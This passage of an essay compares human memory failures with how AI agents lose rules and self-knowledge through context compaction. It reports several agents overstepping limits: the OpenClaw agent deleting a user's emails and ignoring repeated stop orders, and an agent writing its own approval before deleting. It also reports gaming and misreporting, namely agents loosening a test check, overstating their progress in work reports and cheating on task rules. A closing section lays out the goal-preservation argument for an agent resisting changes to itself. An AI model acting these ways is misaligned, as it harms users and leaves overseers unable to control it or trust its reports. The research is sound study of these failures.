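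Persistence is remembering what one would rather forget, and in people it depends heavily on emotion. Schacter cites a study that measured activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, while people watched emotional films. That activity correlated at .93 with how much they recalled three weeks later. A drug that blocks the effects of stress hormones also weakened people's memory for the emotional parts of a story. Agents have no known counterpart to this mechanism.

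The closest agent failure is a wrong diagnosis that each summary carries forward. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that such an error can become permanent if the only archive is a summary. Statements that were once true cause the same problem. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory system never received. The old note remained every time, and the agent granted about 70% of the requests. When the same session included the change, both memory products updated the note and the agent granted none.

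A sound lesson can also persist into a task where it doesn't apply. In an example from *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an agent with a lesson about melting points kept waiting for a plateau in a task about a threshold, although it already had the answer.

These cases share little with traumatic memory except that something stays too long. A trauma survivor may remember accurately and wish to forget, while the agent has wrong or irrelevant information and no reason to doubt it. Checking the facts can help the agent, but it would not stop a traumatic memory from returning. When Kwon let three models check Alice's clearance against a reliable directory, they made no wrong grants.

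### Failures that the scheme does not fit

Schacter's categories describe how a memory goes wrong, not what it is about. Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. All of these losses would count as transience, although losing a ban on touching the live database is far more serious than losing the colour of a button.

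A permission that becomes too broad, like the one for billing code in the online-shop summary, doesn't fit well either. The summary names the right person and refers to something that happened. The nearest human category is gist-based error, which Schacter puts under misattribution, along with failures that have quite different remedies.

Developers mainly need to know which step to repair, and *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by that step. It traces 160 failures from four memory systems, each to the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have let the system answer correctly. For example, a system might store a user's preference correctly and then overwrite it during a later update. The user would see forgetting, but the developer would have to fix the update. Using such diagnoses to revise the systems' prompts improved performance by up to 7.6 percentage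 points. However, automatic tracing is still unreliable. With GPT-5.4, the better of the paper's two methods found the faulty operation in only 46% of cases.

### Whether the benefits carry over

Schacter also links each sin to a benefit, or at least to a useful process, but an agent can show the same symptom without any benefit.

| Sin | Benefit for people, according to Schacter | Counterpart in agents |
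|---|---|---|
| Transience | Clears away information that is no longer needed | Yes: a shorter context saves space and money, though deletion often works as well as a summary |
| Absent-mindedness | Allows routine action without storing every detail | None for an ignored rule, which still takes up space in the context |
| Blocking | Keeps competing memories from all coming to mind at once | Partial: leaving a log closed saves space, but retrieving the wrong fact has no benefit |
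| Misattribution | Avoids storing the source of every experience | Weak: source labels prevented errors without reducing task success |
| Suggestibility | Comes from the same economy with sources | Weak: an agent can use outside information without treating it as an instruction |
| Bias | Comes from schemas that organize memory and guide expectations; can also make people feel better about themselves | Possible for schemas, since training may help a summarizer judge what matters; none known for self-esteem |
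| Persistence | Preserves memories of danger | Mostly missing: ordinary compaction has no automatic signal that gives dangerous events priority |

Agents could use more of the benefit that persistence gives people. Fear helps people remember a near-disaster without having to decide that it matters, but an agent that nearly deletes a customer database depends on the summarizer's judgment to keep the warning, unless the harness saves it separately.

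## Instructions and commitments that summaries drop

Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before deleting anything. Hours later, the agent has to remember that rule when it is about to delete something. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which is remembering to do something, or not to do it, later. People often fail at it because nothing reminds them of an intention they still have. Agents can fail this way too, but compaction can also remove the instruction itself.

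### Intentions and cues

The psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel developed the standard laboratory test, in which people work on one task, such as judging whether strings of letters are real words, while remembering to do something else without a reminder. An event-based intention is to act when something happens, such as pressing a key whenever an animal word appears, while a time-based intention is to act at a certain time.

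Events usually make better reminders than times do. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (1995), in *Aging and Prospective Memory*, found that older adults did as well as younger ones when they had to act on seeing a particular word, but worse when they had to act every ten minutes. However, *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* (2026) found that people did worse on event-based tasks than on time-based ones in a simulation of household chores.

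A cue brings an intention to mind best when the task at hand already makes people process it. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* describes an experiment in which people judged whether strings of letters were words and also had to respond to a target, which appeared just once, after more than 500 strings. By then they had largely stopped watching for it. People usually still responded if the target was a specific word, but they usually didn't if it was a less obvious feature, such as a word's first letter. The task made people recognize the words, but they could do it without noticing the first letter.

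Parents who forget a baby in a hot car have no such cue. *Prospective memory* describes a father who drove his usual route to work instead of turning toward the daycare center. His infant son, asleep in the back seat, died. Schacter notes that such deaths became more common after safety experts advised parents to move infant seats away from the airbags and into the back, where drivers are less likely to see the child. Some devices now provide a cue by reminding drivers to check the back seat.

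A reminder can prevent such a death because the father never lost the intention. If a colleague had asked about his son that morning, he would presumably have remembered at once. *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* distinguishes remembering *what* needs doing from remembering *that* something needs doing, and the father failed only to remember that something needed doing. An agent whose summary leaves out a rule has lost what needs doing, so a reminder will help only if it restates the rule. If the rule is still in the agent's context and the agent breaks it anyway, a better cue might be enough.

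### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. The setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without asking.

Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, including a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands to delete old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she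 ran to the computer and shut it down. Reports of the damage range from hundreds of emails to the entire inbox.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation for the deletions to Yue herself, who had some doubts about it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but told a commenter she might have missed one. Losing the original rule also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after new messages telling it to stop.

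Still, the rule was easy to lose because it existed only in the chat. After Yue complained, the agent wrote it into OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that a rule in this file effectively survives compaction.

### Repeating the inbox test

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an inbox of 460 emails to an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and asked it to go through them all and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The agent then received a message such as "Keep going", which gave no permission to delete.

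The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 runs five times from that run's summary, so the result is less precise than 100 independent sessions would give.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Losing the rule seems to have made deletions much more likely, though the agent still deleted nothing in most sessions without it.

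Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. These agents had the rule in context but did not follow it. The summaries may have weakened the reminder's effect, since at least one described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

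### How many rules survive

The inbox test used one rule, but Wang and colleagues also built CONPACT, which tests 15 side constraints, such as "Reply in bullet points only" and a ban on sending emails for the user. They inserted each constraint into the first message of 150 long histories, split evenly among chats, tool use and web research. A model then judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. It agreed with a human judge on all 50 summaries that both checked.

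Retention averaged 17% but varied widely between summarizers. The table gives the results for two models with two prompts. Anthropic's prompt calls for anything that would help the agent continue, while Pi's has a section for the user's constraints.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
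| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its histories were about twice as long. Pi's section for constraints helped both models with tool use and research but not with chat.

Summaries were also more likely to keep rules that appeared later in the history. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first message of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised retention of rules from the first message to 59%. Calling a rule important raised retention from 24% to 38% when the user had not said how long the rule applied. Repeating a rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

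Wang and colleagues then tested behaviour with multiple-choice questions. For example, a user who wants to approve every message asks the agent to email Sarah, and the model must choose between showing a draft and sending the email. A model that ignored the rules and guessed would be right half the time.

| What gpt-oss-120b received | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 46% | 49% | 51% |
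| Full history with the rule | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Compacted history | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Compacted history, then the rule | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Compaction made the model less likely to follow the rules, but the model also often broke them when it had the full history. In those cases the rules were still stored, as the father's intention was, but the model didn't apply them. It did best with a compacted history followed by the rule. Putting the rule just before the question may also have helped, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having less text to read.

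In another test, which covered six of the constraints, the same model answered freely and used tools. It complied 73% of the time when given the full history, 32% when given the summary, and almost always when the rule came after the summary.

The inserted rules were somewhat artificial, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. But the model chose the compliant answer more than 80% of the time after compaction, even with a method that kept fewer than 1% of the constraints. Losing a rule matters most when it asks for something the agent would not otherwise do, and perhaps many of these constraints asked for what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

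### Scores that hide lost rules

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch or trained small language models. The researchers triggered compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

The timing of compaction made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although the scores for training models varied too much to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers, however, rose from 0.38 with the earliest compaction to about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference for Claude Opus.

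A model can score well on a task even when its summaries drop some of the task's rules. The program-rebuilding task had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out 0.92 of them on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Some of this increase is probably due to the mix of models, because the later summaries came mostly from the models that lost the most rules. When compaction was set to trigger earliest, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus.

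| Model | Average rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three | First violation came before any compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 10 of 12 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 1 of 11 runs |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 0 of 10 runs |

The last column covers only runs in which the agent broke a rule. Salle and colleagues concluded that cheating began before the first compaction. This holds for Claude Opus, which typically broke a rule within its first 30 or so steps, so lost rules can't explain most of its cheating. The two GPT models nearly always broke a rule later, usually after a summary had left it out. That timing is weak evidence that the loss caused the cheating, because these models' summaries left out most of the rules at nearly every compaction.

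Salle and colleagues therefore compared rules that a summary had kept with rules it had dropped, using only runs with no violation before the first compaction. Before the next compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the dropped rules and 0.3% of the kept ones. There were only 26 violations in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81% of the 269 user instructions that still applied. It lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a file alone.

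Among instructions that became relevant again, the agent violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance. The inbox experiment gives stronger evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour, probably because nearly every step there was an opportunity to break it.

Ordinary benchmark scores can miss such violations. When Salle and colleagues gave zero to every run that broke a rule, average scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while the ordinary scores stayed roughly flat. Longer runs have both more compactions and more chances to break a rule, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of compaction.

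### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

The 17% average in CONPACT covers eight methods, two of which don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, so both kept almost none of the rules from the first message. Summaries by open-weight models kept 9% on average, and those by GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%.

Differences between models could explain much of the remaining gap. In the program-rebuilding runs, which used the same harness and three rules, Claude Opus's summaries kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. The real coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so their summaries may have been closer to Claude Opus's.

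The two studies also counted different kinds of instructions. CONPACT covers only side constraints, but more than a third of the instructions in the real sessions were feature requirements. Summaries of those sessions kept about 64% of the process instructions, which is a fairer comparison with CONPACT than the 81% figure.

CONPACT's chat histories also made retention harder, because they joined an average of 128 separate conversations and a rule from the first one had little to do with most of what followed. A summarizer might reasonably have treated the rule as part of a finished task, although under the default wording it applied for the rest of the session. In a real session, an instruction usually concerns the current work, and the agent may repeat it along the way.

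Joining conversations can't explain all the losses. The 100,000-token research histories were single, unbroken runs, and the GitHub constraints were real instructions in the sessions that followed from them. The open-weight models lost most of the constraints in both cases. The choice of summarizer therefore seems to matter most, but nobody has yet run the same models on both sets of histories.

Neither percentage applies to compaction in general. A developer who wants to know how many rules an agent loses has to test the model, prompt and kind of session the agent will use.

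### Why summaries lose rules first

If summarizers favour what the agent needs to continue, as Salle and colleagues suspect, they will often drop rules first. An agent rebuilding a program has to know which program it is, but it needs to know that the internet is off limits only to continue correctly. Salle and colleagues asked in their summarization prompt for constraints that should persist, and the models still left them out.

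If a summary omits a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can still find it in the code, but it can't recover an omitted instruction not to touch the billing code that way. The agent obeys that instruction by leaving the billing code alone, so even hours of obedience may leave no trace in the record for the next summarizer.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Position also contributes, because users often state their rules at the start of a session, where CONPACT's summaries were most likely to lose them. The summaries were also very short. At 100,000 tokens, the histories were on average 182 times as long as what remained after compaction.

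Agents sometimes bring a constraint back into the recent messages by restating it as they work. This is why keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the GitHub constraints, even though users had stated them at the beginning.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is pinning, which means keeping an instruction word for word through every compaction. All three of the program-rebuilding rules were in the user's first message, so a harness that always kept that message would have kept them. Yue's instruction came in the middle of a longer exchange, so the harness would have to keep later messages too. These need not take up much of the context, since CONPACT's tool-use histories averaged 9 user messages in about 120 turns, but they would take up more if a user pasted in long documents.

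Restating the rule after each compaction also works fairly well, but a user who has to do this takes on the agent's prospective memory problem. Compaction happens at unpredictable times, often while nobody is watching, so the user has no good cue to restate the rule. A harness can restate it automatically, but only if it has stored the rule.

Asking the summarizer more firmly is less reliable. Wang and colleagues told two models to preserve and explicitly state every lasting constraint in the chat histories. Retention rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

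They had much more success with a separate extractor. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction that should last. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The extractor's input is only the user's message, the agent's previous reply and the existing list, so it doesn't have to find a rule among 100,000 tokens of other material.

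This method kept 90% of the rules in chats, 94% in tool use and 95% in research. It raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from about 54% to 93–96%. Processing the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

These results are for the 15 inserted rules, most of which are short and clearly worded. Real instructions, such as a passing remark that the accounts team is still using a spreadsheet, can be harder to recognize. The extractor did worst on rules about actions, which prevent deletions and unwanted emails, keeping 88% of them. The retention score also doesn't penalize an extractor for storing a one-off request as a lasting rule.

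An agent can break a rule that is still in its context, as the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder showed. Like the back-seat reminder, a check by the harness can come when it is needed, just before a dangerous action. Wang and colleagues' delete tool ran without an approval step. If the harness had required the user to approve each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything on its own, whatever the summary contained.

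These remedies work, which suggests that agents gain almost nothing from losing rules. Dropping an old tool result frees thousands of tokens, but the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" takes up only about ten, and losing it could be disastrous. The extractor leaves the summary unchanged, so an agent can keep most of its rules and nearly all the space that compaction saves.

Forgetting an instruction can help when the instruction no longer applies. People in prospective memory experiments sometimes respond to a target after the researchers have told them the task is over. The extractor could cause a similar error, because it adds rules to its list but cannot remove them. If Yue had approved the agent's suggestions and told it to go ahead, the list would still have included her instruction to wait. A harness that stores rules separately therefore needs a way to cancel them when the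 user does. Compaction is a poor way to remove expired rules, because it can drop a rule that still applies just as easily.

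## What a summary does to an agent's knowledge of itself

An agent that continues from a summary has to learn from that summary what it has been doing. Self-knowledge here means knowing what it has done, what it can do, and why it made its decisions, none of which requires consciousness. People who lose nearly all their memories of specific events can still keep some self-knowledge, but it is mostly knowledge of what they are like. To finish a task, an agent depends much more on knowing what it did and why.

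### Knowing one's traits without remembering one's past

After a cardiac arrest, a 79-year-old man known as D.B. could not recall anything he had ever done. *Sameness and the self* reports that researchers twice asked him to judge which personality traits described him, and also asked the daughter he lived with to rate him. His two sets of answers were consistent and agreed with hers, and he did as well as healthy people his age.

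The psychologists Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus explain such cases with trait summaries. On their account, someone who has often been generous comes to store "I am generous" as general knowledge, and looks this up when asked whether they are generous. If people instead searched their memories for generous acts, answering the question should make them quicker to recall one afterwards. In Klein and Loftus's experiments, answering generally didn't speed up recall.

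People seem able to update these summaries without episodic memory. K.C. lost his memory for personal events in a motorcycle accident, which also changed him from an outgoing thrill-seeker into a reserved man, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. He could still largely update his knowledge of his own traits. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, could not update hers to reflect how dementia had changed her. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference to semantic memory, which was largely intact in K.C. but badly impaired in K.R.

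This evidence comes from a handful of patients and is mixed. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* argues that patients may work out their traits by introspection. In *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) tested S.G., a man who had lost memories from before his brain injury and was less certain than other people about his own traits.

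D.B. could accurately judge whether he was friendly, but he could not have said whether he had phoned someone that morning. An agent in the middle of a task often needs this second kind of self-knowledge, such as whether it has already sent an email or run a test.

### Remembering a past that suits the present

People also revise their memories of their past selves to fit what they now believe, the error Schacter calls bias. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) used a survey that asked people about political issues in 1973 and again in 1982, when they were also asked to recall their 1973 answers. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 attitudes than to their actual 1973 answers.

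Conway and Ross (1984) found an error in the other direction. They assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Students who took the course later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the course did not improve their grades. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. In both studies, people seem to have worked backwards from the present, assuming in the first that their politics had stayed the same and in the second that the course had worked.

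A student who has spent weeks on a useless course may feel better believing it helped, which would be one of Taylor's helpful illusions. Critics of the narrative view of the self, to whom Schechtman replies, object that remembering ourselves as better than we were keeps us from noticing and correcting our faults.

It is unclear whether an AI system can have well-being, and there is no evidence that overstating an agent's progress would improve it. A more practical benefit could be that the agent persists, since people who feel capable may try for longer. But in Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiments, summaries made some agents run longer without reliably solving more problems. The user also pays for the extra work and has to deal with the result.

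### Unfinished work reported as done

Agents often misreport their work even without compaction. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported. They also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. One agent said it had fixed missing database tables, but its new code discarded every command that would have created them.

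In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The files all fitted in the models' context windows, so lack of space can't explain this.

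Agents can also understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents label each reply with the stage their task had reached. Midway through tasks, GPT-5.5 labeled only about a tenth of its replies correctly, and when it was wrong, it usually named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra labeled all of its midway replies correctly, once the researchers allowed for its formatting, but it recognized that a task was complete only 48% of the time.

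A summarizer therefore often works from an account that is already wrong. If it copies the agent's claim and leaves out the tool results that contradict it, the agent loses its best chance of noticing the mistake.

### Estimates of ability

Agents also tend to overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. Separate copies of each model then estimated how likely each attempt was to succeed. Some copies saw part of the attempt, and others saw only the task and the finished code.

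| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate a quarter of the way through | Three-quarters through | From the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the copies saw more of the attempt, but was higher again among those that saw only the result. An agent reading "Added charge labels" in a summary similarly learns the outcome but not how difficult the work was. But the drop in confidence was of little use for predicting failure, since it was about as large for successful attempts as for failed ones. Asking the models to look for bugs in the finished code helped more, reducing the share of failed attempts that they rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%.

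These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models read the logs of their own runs and predicted their scores on hidden tests. Every model overestimated its scores, by an average of 13 to 40 points, so keeping the log doesn't make an agent's estimate of its ability accurate.

Models also don't seem to have a reliable trait summary in their weights. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that leading models' predictions about their own behaviour matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own. Unlike D.B., who knew his own personality, the leading models seemed to know how AI assistants behave in general.

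### Decisions that lose their reasons

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what compaction does to an agent's knowledge of its own decisions. Woolford and Suzuki found a real session in which a user wanted text copied from a terminal to paste without stray line breaks. The agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in Pi, worked out that it could intercept the terminal's copy function and decided to do so, but compaction happened before it had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

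Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before that compaction. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of the 35 runs with Pi's ordinary summary. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi does not pass to the summarizer. Of the 35 summaries, 26 flatly described the approach as impossible.

Some agents then treated this verdict as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to intercept the copy. Woolford and Suzuki compare this to choice blindness, in which people who are secretly given the option they rejected explain why they chose it. But the wrong verdict can't explain everything, because Qwen's success was not clearly related to how negative its summary was. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the work as a finished investigation, and the agent never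 returned to its plan.

The agent did better with a method Woolford designed. The method keeps the user's messages and everything the agent wrote except its reasoning, lists its tool calls, and lets the agent search the full log. With this method, Qwen followed the plan in 24 of 35 runs. This is only one case, chosen because compaction had caused trouble in it.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. They stopped successful runs partway, had twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let an agent continue from the result. By a model's count, the compressed histories preserved 69% of the information needed to continue, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. The agents finished 57% of the tasks, although a limit on further steps probably caused some of the failures.

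In one task, the agent was looking for a school with a Latin name that was formed from a girls' school and a boys' school. Its last search before compaction found Emmanuel College, which matched the description except that *Emmanuel* is Hebrew. The original agent kept searching and found the right school. But one summary listed Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that received it submitted a wrong answer two steps later.

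Both studies tested how agents continued their work. No published study seems to compare how often agents make false progress reports before and after compaction, or how well they predict their own success from a summary and from the full history. So the rates of false reports and overconfidence above can't be attributed to compaction.

### When "tests fixed" enters a summary

Suppose the agent in the online-shop session writes a test that simulates a slow payment and requires exactly one charge. The shop makes two charges, so the test fails. After several failed repairs, the agent changes the check from `expect(charges).toBe(1)` to `expect(charges).toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any number of charges except zero, and the test passes. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a real agent making the same kind of change, and another removing a failing test and then reporting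 a 100% pass rate.

The mistake could then spread like this:

1. The agent writes "The checkout test passes now", and the summarizer shortens this to "Tests fixed".
2. The agent makes `retry.py` try failed payments more often. Some customers now pay three times, but the test still passes, so the agent concludes that the change is safe.
3. The next summary reads "Double charges fixed; all tests pass". It can't mention the loosened check, because the first summary left it out.
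4. A customer complains about being charged three times. The agent rules out the checkout code, since its tests pass, and starts investigating the payment company.

Each step after the first is reasonable given the summary. Rerunning the test would not reveal the problem, because the test is wrong. The project's version history would show the change to the check, but an agent that reads "Tests fixed" has no reason to look there. Writing "Charge test passes only because I loosened the check; two charges still occur" would have prevented the later mistakes and taken about a dozen words.

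A summarizer can produce such a line by separating actions from results. The summarizer in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) is told to distinguish what the agent did, what effect it observed, and which claims of completion remain unresolved. Recording when the agent checked also helps. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), researchers made a database fault recur about once a second, and 11 of 17 agents reported it fixed after a check that succeeded only in the brief gap before the fault returned.

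### What can be general and what needs the record

An agent's knowledge of its abilities can safely be general, much like a trait summary. "Solves about a third of tasks like this one" is useful without the individual runs, as long as it comes from many test results and not from the agent's opinion of itself. The summary also needs to be updated when the developer changes the model. Otherwise the agent, like K.R., will have an accurate description of its former self.

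An agent needs a record of what it has done, but its files may already hold part of that record. Chen and colleagues had coding agents start three-quarters of the way through a task with neither the history nor a summary. The agents solved 72% of the tasks when they started from the partly changed code, compared with 16% when they started from the original code with the same number of steps. Web searches leave no such trace, and at the same stage, agents without the history solved only 7% of the search tasks. A summary raised this to 35%. Even in coding, the files may not show which attempts failed, or that a test that now passes once had a stricter check.

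A summary needs to treat reasons with the most care, because an agent can easily rediscover a doubt without rediscovering what settled it. Some of Woolford and Suzuki's uncompacted agents also worried that intercepting the copy function might be impossible or fragile, but they still had the earlier work that answered them. A summary should record the objection together with the answer, or at least show where to find them. With Woolford's method, six agents recovered their earlier plan by searching the log, and five of them carried it out. The sixth found it only after settling on another approach. These agents had instructions explaining what compaction had removed and how to get it back. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the instructions but kept the search tool, no agents asked about their earlier decisions.

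## Whether a goal-directed agent would resist lossy summaries of itself

An agent that understood how much a summary can change its later decisions might try to avoid being summarized. A well-known argument implies that it would, at least if the summary threatened its goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions, the measures by which they rank outcomes. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of an agent that wants to play good chess, which should resist losing that goal because it will play less good chess once it wants something else. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a worse case, in which someone gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books.

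Bostrom (2012) called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom included the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and a discussion of the book by IEET, an ethics institute, describes goal-content integrity as closely related to self-preservation.

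Applied to compaction, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent judges possible futures by the goal it has now.
2. A summary may change the goal it acts on later.
3. The agent foresees this.
4. So the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

An agent can have a reason to protect its goal without having a reason to refuse compaction, because it might be able to keep the goal when it compacts. The argument also gives the agent no reason to keep memories of particular events unless it needs them to achieve the goal.

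### Which agents would protect their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that protects its goal values an action *a* like this:

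*Q*(*a*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h*) + *γV*ₜ(*h*; *π*ₜ₊₁)]

Here *h* is the history after the action, *u*ₜ is the agent's present utility function, and *π*ₜ₊₁ is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow after the change. *V*ₜ is the value of everything that happens later, also measured by *u*ₜ, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it uses this formula. A hedonistic agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep its current policy, whatever changes it makes to itself.

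Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the top score of 1. Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games with its old utility function and 10% with the new one, which gives it no reason to win.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Changes the goal |
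| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. Only the realistic agent has a reason to preserve its utility function, and any changes it makes to itself are harmless by the standard of its original goal. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not change its utility function relied on the assumption that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Under that assumption, even an ignorant agent keeps its goal, because it expects no gain from a change.

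An agent that doesn't know its context will be compacted would plan as if it would keep all of it. It would have no reason to prefer a good summary to a bad one.

Compaction doesn't fit the model exactly, because the model's agents make every change themselves and know what it will do. A harness usually triggers compaction, and the agent can't know in advance what the summary will leave out. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* comes closer to this situation by treating an agent's memory as part of an environment that can alter it.

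### Where the goal is stored

An agent's goals can be in the model's weights, in a prompt that the harness sends with every request, or only in the conversation. Compaction can lose or change only goals stored in the conversation. Some systems avoid the problem by keeping the task prompt fixed. In *RECAP* (2026), the agent continues after each compaction with the original task prompt, the summary and its latest step. The agents in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* continue from the exact question and a summary. Pi, by contrast, eventually summarizes the user's first message, after which the agent has only the summarizer's wording of the goal.

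Some apparent losses of a goal are losses of a rule or a plan. An agent can keep the same final goal when a summary drops a project rule, such as a client's veto on a particular database, though Zahn and Chana call this goal drift. The agent that Woolford and Suzuki studied still had the goal of fixing the copied text after compaction, but it had lost its decision about how to do so. They cite a tradition in which an intention is a commitment that an agent doesn't reconsider without a reason, and suggest that this agent reconsidered without one. A rational agent would care about losing a good plan only to the extent that the loss made failure more likely.

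### Whether real agents fit the argument

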